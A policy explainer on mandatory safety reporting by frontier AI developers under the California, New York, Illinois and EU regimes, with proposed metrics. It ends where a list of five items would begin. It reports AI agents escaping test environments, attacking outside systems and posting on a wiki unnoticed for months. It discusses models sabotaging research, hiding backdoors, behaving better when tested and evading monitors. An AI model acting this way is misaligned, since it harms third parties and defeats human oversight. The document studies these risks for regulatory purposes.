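# Required Reporting of Safety Performance by AI Developers and the Staged Adoption of Measures

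## Why safety figures are wanted and what AI developers must report now

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on the safety of their work. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and a Californian law has applied since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Lawmakers usually call these companies frontier developers, and identify them by the computing power used to train a model and sometimes by revenue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both frontier developers.

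Under these laws, a developer must draw up a safety plan, describe how it tested a new model, and tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. The laws mostly let the developer choose which figures to give and how to calculate them. A safety measure (or metric) is a defined quantity, with a stated method of calculation, meant to show how safe a developer's models or practices are. For example, a measure could be the number of times in a quarter that a company's models entered someone else's computer system without permission. This measure would first need definitions of entry and permission, and a rule for when to count two events as one.

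### Who holds the evidence

A developer can test a model before announcing it, read the records of what the model did, and learn which safeguards failed. Governments, hospitals that buy the product, and the public see only the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to publish. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may see nothing.

This imbalance became a political issue in 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' websites and systems. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) put the number of such incidents in the dozens by November. In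 a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and many other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also said that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. This is somewhat overstated, because the larger developers publish long documents about each new model, though they decide what those documents include.

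Voluntary promises have the same limit. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Companies that sign such an accord can still choose what to show auditors and what to tell the public.

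People outside the companies want the information for different purposes, which call for different kinds of report. An emergency office needs to hear about a dangerous event within hours, and a few paragraphs of plain description are enough. In its opening findings, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives as a reason for the law that incident reports let the government monitor and respond if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. A business choosing between two models needs information that lets it compare them. A legislator deciding whether to tighten the rules needs to know whether safety is getting better or worse across the industry.

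Models are hard to compare using written descriptions, or using figures that each company has calculated in its own way. Suppose two developers each report that their model refused 99% of dangerous requests. One tested its model with 200 questions written by its own staff. The other hired experienced attackers and recorded 10,000 attempts. Both reports may be true, but a reader who concludes from them that the two models are equally safe would be mistaken.

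### Some vocabulary

Measures of safety performance can describe inputs, processes or outcomes. An input measure counts resources, such as staff who test models for safety full time. A process measure records whether people carried out a step, for example by giving the share of new models that outside testers examined before release. An outcome measure records results, such as the number of people who lost money in frauds committed using a model.

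Measures also differ in timing. A leading measure changes before harm occurs, such as the number of known security flaws that a company has left unrepaired for over a month. A lagging measure counts harm already done, such as injuries. Measures of inputs and processes tend to lead and measures of outcomes tend to lag, but there are exceptions. For example, if a model gets out of its test environment and does no damage, the escape is an outcome of the company's containment work and also a warning of worse incidents.

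The laws below mainly cover catastrophes. A count of catastrophes is a lagging outcome measure that everyone hopes will stay at zero, so it is of little use for judging whether one year was safer than the last.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy specialists, who set out principles for a narrower law in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The result was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Assembly staff described as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

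California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties, four of which produce information about safety.

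- **A framework.** A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. The plan has ten prescribed topics, and the developer must report major changes within 30 days, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. One of the topics is the set of thresholds by which the company decides that a model has become dangerous. The company chooses those thresholds.
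- **A transparency report.** With each new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may put all this in its system card, the document that developers already publish with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.
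- **A summary of internal risk.** Every three months a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is confidential. The company may also propose a different reasonable schedule in writing, so even the reporting period can vary from one developer to another.
- **Incident reports.** Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The limit falls to 24 hours where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

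The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk coming true, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Most of these categories apply only after someone has been harmed, which is why, as CalMatters reported, campaigners wanted a lower bar after the attacks of 2026. The 15 days run from discovery, but the act does not define "discover", so lawyers advise each company to settle on its own definition. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

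SB 53 contains many exact numbers, but nearly all of them are thresholds and deadlines. Training compute is the only technical quantity the statute says how to calculate. The developer must add the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that used in the original training run. The total determines whether the law covers the company. It measures an input and describes the model's scale, and the act does not require a developer well above the threshold to publish it.

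From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Every developer uses the same statutory definition of an incident, so their reports can be added up. However, the act does not require anyone to report exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. The state's report would therefore count four incidents in a thousand agent tasks the same as four in a hundred million.

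### New York and Illinois

Before signing New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The two laws now have largely identical scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it mainly requires large developers to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

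The new state bodies may matter more for measurement than the text of the act. An office called DIGIT will oversee the developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. If the centre ran the same tests in the same way on every company's models, New York would have comparable figures even though the law does not specify any. It is not yet known whether the centre will do this.

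Illinois became the third state to legislate when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes that the act closely mirrors the other two states' laws, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three. Illinois adds a compulsory yearly independent audit. The act's general duties begin at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

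A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, so two companies with very different frameworks can both pass. The Illinois audits will therefore provide some evidence of whether developers meet their commitments, but much less evidence of which developers pose the greater risk. Like California, Illinois and New York use training compute and revenue to determine who must comply, but let each developer choose which safety figures to report.

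All three states let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. A good federal definition of a common measure could therefore spare companies from calculating the same thing in three ways. No equivalent federal requirements exist yet. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, but Tam notes that none has become law.

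### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers providers of general-purpose AI models and adds duties where a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

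A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the act. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send the regulator, the AI Office, a Model Report for each covered model, with the company's risk analysis, test results and reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The public sees at most a summary of the Model Report. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

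The act comes closer to uniform calculation than any of the American laws, in two places. Article 55 requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools", although the act does not specify which. Providers must also document the computing power and energy used in training, and Article 53 lets the European Commission set methods for calculating these, expressly to make the documentation comparable and verifiable. European lawmakers therefore addressed the problem for compute and energy, but the act contains no equivalent list of safety results for which calculation methods can be set.

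These regimes differ, but they all centre on a safety framework that developers publish or file. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

### What numbers the present duties yield

| Quantity | Where it arises | Do all developers calculate it the same way? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
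| Training compute | All four regimes | Broadly, under rules in the laws or official guidance | The scale of a model (input) |
| Annual revenue | The US state laws | Yes, by ordinary accounting | The size of the company |
| Energy used in training | EU | The Commission may set a method | Resources consumed (input) |
| Number of serious incidents | All four regimes, if the authority counts the reports | Developers share a definition within each regime, but none reports exposure | Harm done, and some near misses (mostly lagging outcome) |
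| Results of safety tests | Transparency reports and Model Reports | No | Whatever the developer chose to test |

Test results bear most directly on safety but have no settled method, and readers can learn little about safety from the quantities that do have one. A reader can learn a good deal about two developers from their transparency reports, but to determine which model is safer, or whether the industry improved over a year, the reader would have to recalculate the figures from underlying data that the laws do not require anyone to release.

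### The case for disclosure and the case against stopping there

Defenders of this arrangement argue that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way out. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the claims, and the accumulated evidence informs the next law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, similarly concludes that compulsory transparency is the right place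 to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The point about speed is especially strong for safety figures. A test may separate risky models from harmless ones this year, but next year every model may pass it, or every model may fail it. A legislature that had written the test into a statute would then collect a useless number until it amended the law. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome, one to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives developers' reports. The report discloses these moves, which are relevant when weighing its argument but do not make it wrong.

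A harder problem is that the argument assumes the disclosures will be useful as evidence. If each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, regulators will collect more and more separate accounts but may never be able to tell from them whether the risk is rising. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly accept this, writing that California will need stronger evaluation and assessment and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice still open to the state, so a regulator could ask for much more than the text of SB 53 does.

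Critics think that requiring disclosure without setting standards is a mistake. The ARI letter calls voluntary transparency progress but argues that it will keep falling short until government sets binding standards and independent auditors check compliance. The letter concerns federal law, but both objections also apply to SB 53, which lets companies write their own frameworks and doesn't require outside verification. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. If so, waiting for better evidence means starting oversight when it is more difficult.

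Neither side says much about figures that every company would report. The ARI letter calls for standards, evaluations and audits but doesn't name any quantity that companies should report. An auditor can confirm that a company calculated a number the way it said it did, but someone still has to decide that every company should calculate that number, and how.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

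California's government has since moved partly towards the critics' position. After the agent attacks, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law. The governor's office released their report, prepared with four outside experts, on 18 November 2026. Under the proposals, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards that every large developer must meet. Independent evaluators would test models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

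The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode supporting the plan, that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. They would also have to disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

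Reporting harmless losses of control would make the incident count closer to a leading measure, since escapes that do no damage are presumably much more common than disasters. The compute disclosure would be a larger change. It would be the first figure that any of these American laws required developers to calculate and report regularly as an indicator of danger, specifically the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human input. The share of computing power is still an input measure, and it indicates only roughly how far that process has gone.

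The automated share would also need a careful definition. Suppose that in one quarter a company spends 55 units of computing power on serving customers, 30 on experiments directed by staff, and 15 on experiments directed by AI agents. The automated share is 15% of all computing power, or a third of the computing power spent on research. If the company reclassifies 5 of the agents' units as product engineering, the first figure drops to 10%, even though the work is the same. Wiblin raises the same worry, that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot get around the definition by relabeling their work.

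No bill had been introduced by 5 December 2026 because the legislature was between sessions. The old two-year session ended on 30 November, and its pending bills died with it. Members can introduce new ones from 7 December, when they meet for a couple of hours before a recess that lasts until 4 January, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Newsom said in late November that the administration had written legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that on 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and promised an executive order the following week so that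 agencies could prepare. The article mentions two proposals, one from Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and one from Senator Jerry McNerney on safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

Much now depends on Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on 4 January and has promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin points out that the cap on automated research is not among these promises. The compute disclosure is also missing.

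Timing is uncertain too. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and the first quarterly compute figures would cover the opening months of that year. Lawmakers could make it take effect sooner by passing it as an urgency measure, which applies at once but needs two-thirds of both houses, or by passing it in a special session. CalMatters reported that a law from a special session would take effect immediately, but Wiblin puts the delay at about three months after the session closes, which matches the 91st-day rule in the state constitution.

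## Choosing which kinds of safety measure to require

A government that wants common figures from AI developers must decide what they should measure. Early proposals asked mainly for documents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers report how they build and deploy their models, what risks and harms have appeared, and what they do to reduce them. The proposal included near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and left the form of most items open. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on AI systems doing AI research still depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

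Researchers have since proposed specific metrics, and a few developers voluntarily publish some of them. These cover dangerous capabilities, tendency to misbehave, strength of safeguards against misuse, incidents and near misses, human review of AI work, speed of detection and response, and the resources a company devotes to safety.

### Testing models and safeguards

A capability measure records how well a model does something that could cause serious harm. For hacking, a developer can report the share of capture-the-flag exercises in which its model breaks into a practice system and retrieves hidden text. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. A regulator with these figures would have had months of warning before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging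 Face in the summer of 2026.

The tests mainly require staff time to design and computing power to run, and companies already run many of them. But a test stops showing further gains once models score close to its maximum. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's own cyber evaluations. A score with no maximum stays useful for longer. For example, with each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

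Companies often summarize such results as a category. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Fortune (2026) describes a model at this level as one that, given a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, the company should then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The category can prompt a decision, but it doesn't show a regulator how close the next model is to the threshold or whether another company would have set the same threshold.

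Developers often define risk thresholds with words such as "severe" and no measurable condition. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and every framework got less than 25% for defining how much risk the developer would accept. The scoring criteria call for pairs of numbers. Once a risk indicator, such as a hacking score, passes a set value, a control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, must also reach a set value. A regulator that adopted this idea would need figures on both capability and safeguards.

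For safeguards against misuse, the figure could be the share of attempts in which expert attackers, working for a fixed number of hours, get a model to give prohibited help. This would show a regulator how well the safeguards protect the public from a model's dangerous abilities. The figure is among the more expensive to produce, because the test needs skilled people and the company must repeat it whenever the safeguards change. The result also depends heavily on how skilled the attackers are.

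A government team could keep the attackers' skill roughly constant across companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have already given British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used these findings to strengthen their filters. Developers' announcements are often less specific. OpenAI's August statement on Astra says that the company scaled up robustness testing of its safeguards, which does not tell readers how often attacks succeeded.

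A model can also cause harm when nobody is misusing it. Misalignment evaluations place a model in staged situations and record how often it cheats, deceives or sabotages. For example, a developer might report the percentage of staged research tasks in which its model tampers with the results to look successful, and a regulator could track that percentage from one model to the next. Chan and colleagues rate these tests as highly feasible because many companies and outside groups already run them. Several developers publish the results in their system cards, and Anthropic published a separate report on the alignment risks of Mythos Preview in April 2026. However, staged tasks are shorter and simpler than real research, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

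Developers can also test whether their oversight systems would notice a model working against the developer. These tests are harder to make realistic, and a company has good reason to keep the details private, so a regulator would want a summary figure at most.

### Recording what happened

An incident count records what models did in real use. A regulator might ask how many times in a quarter a model evaded or tried to evade the company's controls, sorted by severity and including attempts that did no damage. This comes closer than any test score to what the public worries about. Counting incidents is easy, but the monitoring needed to detect them takes a good deal of engineering and computing power.

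A company can report only what it has noticed and is willing to disclose. OpenAI wrote publicly about the Hugging Face attack and the training pause that followed. Then, in early September 2026, evidence emerged of a different swarm of its agents on a German wiki (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode that Saturday, and the agents had posted there for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Any count OpenAI published before then would have omitted this episode. A count alone also favours companies that monitor less, so it needs to come with information about how much activity the company monitored.

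Review of AI work is easier to count. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline for their most capable models are reviewed by a human expert, and how they are reviewed. They expect the cost of producing this figure to be minimal. A regulator would learn how much unreviewed AI work goes into the next model, where errors or sabotage could carry over.

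The weakness is that a reviewer who glances at a change and approves it counts the same as one who studies it for an hour. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-written code, which suggests complete coverage, but it does not describe what the review involves. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Unless the time spent on review has also grown eightfold, each line now gets less attention. A more useful figure comes from Anthropic's retrospective analysis, which found that an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

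Speed of response determines how long a misbehaving model can keep acting. A suitable measure is the median time from the start of an unauthorised action to its detection, and from detection until someone stops it. The company's logs should already contain most of the data, so the extra cost is small. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

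These are intended times, and a regulator would want the times achieved. When the clock starts matters even more. OpenAI starts it when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so if an agent goes unnoticed for two months, those months don't count toward the average. Until the summer, OpenAI had not applied this kind of monitoring to all training and other model runs that used tools. A company could therefore report short response times while leaving much of its activity unmonitored.

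### Counting compute and staff

OpenAI also disclosed that the new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. A regulator can use a figure like this to see whether a company backs its promises with resources, and finance and infrastructure teams can easily supply it.

The percentage can be misleading. If a company monitors only half of its inference, a 20% overhead on that half is 10% of the total. If its engineers then halve the same monitor's overhead, the figure drops to 5% with no loss of safety. A company could also double the overhead of a monitor that misses most problems and appear to have improved.

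Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report the number and seniority of their researchers by team, leaving out product and business staff. Personnel departments already hold most of this information. A regulator could use it to see whether a company's safety teams grow along with the rest of its research. But hiring also depends on funding and the labour market, and it is hard to tell from a job title what someone works on.

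### Tracking how far AI does the research

Compute and staffing figures also help show how much of the work of building new models is now done by AI systems. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures for this in March 2026. They are concerned about what they call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight people achieve.

Automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems produce code and experiments faster than people can check them, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the familiarity needed to spot errors. But AI agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them constantly, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend more time on checking. Nobody can calculate the gap directly, so the 14 measures provide different kinds of indirect evidence about it. The ratings below, from Chan and colleagues, show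 how feasible each measure is and how sensitive it is for the company.

| Measure | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | Scores on AI research and engineering tasks | High | Low |
| 2. Comparison with people | Performance of AI alone, people alone, and people with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of staged problems that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
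| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Scores for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff survey | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | How far AI takes part in major research decisions | Low to moderate | High |
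| 8. Researchers' time | Share of time on each activity, including checking AI work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI outputs with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
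| 12. Distribution of compute | Compute used for each kind of activity | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Capital share | Compute costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Almost all of these are numbers. The permission list is a description, and the survey on decisions mixes ratings with written comments.

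Developers have already published some of this information voluntarily. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a figure that is not on the list of 14. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below total human working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so time an agent spends stuck on a problem counts the same as time it spends making progress.

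OpenAI argues that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. But most of the 14 measures for tracking this progress lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. AI might also take over nearly every research task without speeding up progress much, because people would still have to choose the direction. If AI then took over that last task, progress could accelerate sharply while most of the measures barely changed.

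### Four figures for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly using industry-wide totals, and they name four promising candidates. Industry-wide totals would protect each company's secrets, but a regulator couldn't tell from them which company had a problem.

A survey of the researchers involved would measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing compute among teams and deploying a model. Respondents would say whether AI produced the initial options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a concern that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI's contribution was and describe any oversight of it. Companies could build the questions into their existing approval process, so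 that staff answer them when they sign off a training run.

A regulator would learn from the survey whether people still make the most important decisions. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but the amount of text is a poor guide to its influence, since a single paragraph of advice can determine the outcome of a training run. The survey answers are subjective, however, and researchers may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. Someone must also define which decisions count. Chan and colleagues list the measure among the most feasible starting points for companies, yet rate its feasibility as only low to moderate, apparently because writing the definitions is harder than collecting the data.

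A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in production code or manipulating a test result. The company would record what the system attempted, when, on which task and with how much autonomy. It would also record how it discovered the attempt, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and why it seems to have happened. To explain why, the company would have to judge whether the system was pursuing a goal of its own or had misread its instructions, which is difficult partly because a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading.

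The count includes failed attempts to subvert research, but it could still be much too low, since a system making such attempts may also try to avoid detection. A rise in the count could mean worse behaviour, more AI activity or better monitoring. Companies would be nervous about publishing the count, because it could damage confidence in their products and point attackers to weaknesses.

The distribution of compute shows how a company divides its computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Internal inference includes the coding and research agents that staff use, so its growth is a sign of automation. Comparing it with the compute used to serve customers helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. Suppose internal inference rises from 10 units to 20. If compute for customers also rises, from 40 units to 80, the company has simply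 doubled in size. If it stays at 40, the company's own staff have become much heavier users of AI.

Companies already track compute closely to control costs, and the main work is sorting it into categories that every company defines the same way. The figures are highly sensitive because competitors could use them to infer a company's resources and plans. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for initial training. California's November recommendations ask for a similar quarterly disclosure.

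OpenAI has shown how informative such figures can be. After it restricted work on Astra in August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the total and the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator who saw only the first figure would have thought the restriction slowed research a great deal.

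Capital share is the simplest of the four to calculate:

capital share = (compute costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

A company that spends $600 million on research compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%, since compute makes up $600 million of its $1 billion total. The share should rise if AI takes over work from people. Existing tax definitions of research spending could help make the share comparable across companies. It also reveals less about a company's strategy than a breakdown of its compute would.

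Capital share also changes for other reasons. If the price of compute falls by a quarter, the share drops to 53% even though the company is doing the same work. If the company instead adds a $500 million training run, the share rises to 73% with no change in who does the research. Chan and colleagues suggest reading capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra money was spent on training or on running agents.

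### Numbers and descriptions

Much of what developers publish now is prose. In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A report that long can hold a lot of evidence, but it is hard to compare with OpenAI's account.

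Charnock and colleagues compiled a table of disclosures about models that developers use internally for privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They reasonably include publicly available models, because a model's internal role matters more here than whether customers have access. Most of the table's 15 items call for descriptions.

| Category | Numbers | Descriptions |
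|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public benchmarks; share of internal inference that goes to these models | How they relate to public models; how their abilities differ |
| Usage | Share of training pipeline changes that an expert reviews; time that models run unsteered, as a rough band from seconds to days | Kinds of task |
| Safety mitigations | Scores on misalignment and monitorability tests | Safeguards in place; how the company has stress-tested them |
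| Governance | Approximate number of staff with access | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; behaviours that the company watches for and its planned responses; how it updates its practices |

Even when developers report numbers, they have some choice in how to calculate them. A developer may calculate the share of internal inference in computing operations, chip-hours or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). If internal models handle 10% of the tokens but need ten times as much computing per token as the others, their share is 10% when measured in tokens and 53% when measured in computing operations.

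If a company cannot provide everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, the differences in ability between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training pipeline changes that experts review. Only the last is a number. None of these matches any of the four that Chan and colleagues recommend for governments, because Charnock and colleagues looked for large benefits with little burden or risk to companies, while Chan and colleagues were willing to ask for sensitive figures that a government would keep confidential. The disclosure table also has no incident count, although according to the accompanying text, information about recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often risks materialise.

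Descriptions are useful. A regulator can't interpret a monitoring figure without knowing what the monitoring looks for, and requiring a company to describe how it would respond to a misbehaving model makes it plan a response. Descriptions are also a sensible starting point where no good definition exists yet. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They did not study the cost, but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company must compile an inventory of its internal models. Later reports could reuse material the company already prepares for system cards and for California's quarterly summaries.

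### What to count when disasters are rare

Outcome measures matter most, since reporting is meant to prevent harm, but a yearly count of catastrophes will almost always be zero. If catastrophes occur independently and on average once in 20 years, the chance of a year without one is about 95%. If the rate doubles, the chance is still about 90%. A regulator who sees a zero can't tell the two rates apart, and might wait decades for enough catastrophes to compare them.

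Near misses ease this problem. If the industry has 40 harmless escapes a year, chance alone would typically shift the number by six or so, so a rise to 80 would stand out. But near misses are a guide to the risk of disaster only if the two rise and fall together. For example, a model that learned to hide its escapes would produce fewer recorded near misses while becoming more dangerous.

Process measures give a regulator many things to count, such as reviews completed, tests run and staff trained. They are also the easiest measures to satisfy without making anything safer. A company can reach 100% human review by letting tired engineers approve hundreds of changes a day. Chan and colleagues' oversight retrospectives address this by recording how many AI outputs turn out to have defects at each level of review. If thoroughly reviewed code has as many defects as unreviewed code, the review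 isn't working. These retrospectives take more effort, because a company has to label which work came from AI and agree on what counts as a defect.

Input measures are easy to collect because accountants and infrastructure teams already keep most of the figures, but they are less closely related to harm than other measures. They are most useful as context for those other measures. For example, a regulator should worry if AI involvement in important decisions increases while defects rise slightly, even though neither change would be alarming by itself.

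### A candidate set for a first requirement

A first requirement should be short enough that companies can calculate every item properly and a small government office can read the results. That rules out several useful measures for now. Safeguard tests need a common team of attackers, so a government institute is better placed to run them than the companies are. Misalignment scores are worth reading in system cards, but a regulator shouldn't rely on them while models may behave differently when tested. The survey on high-stakes decisions could begin as a written description until someone settles which decisions count. Capital share takes little effort to report but is too ambiguous to require on its own.

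Five items remain.

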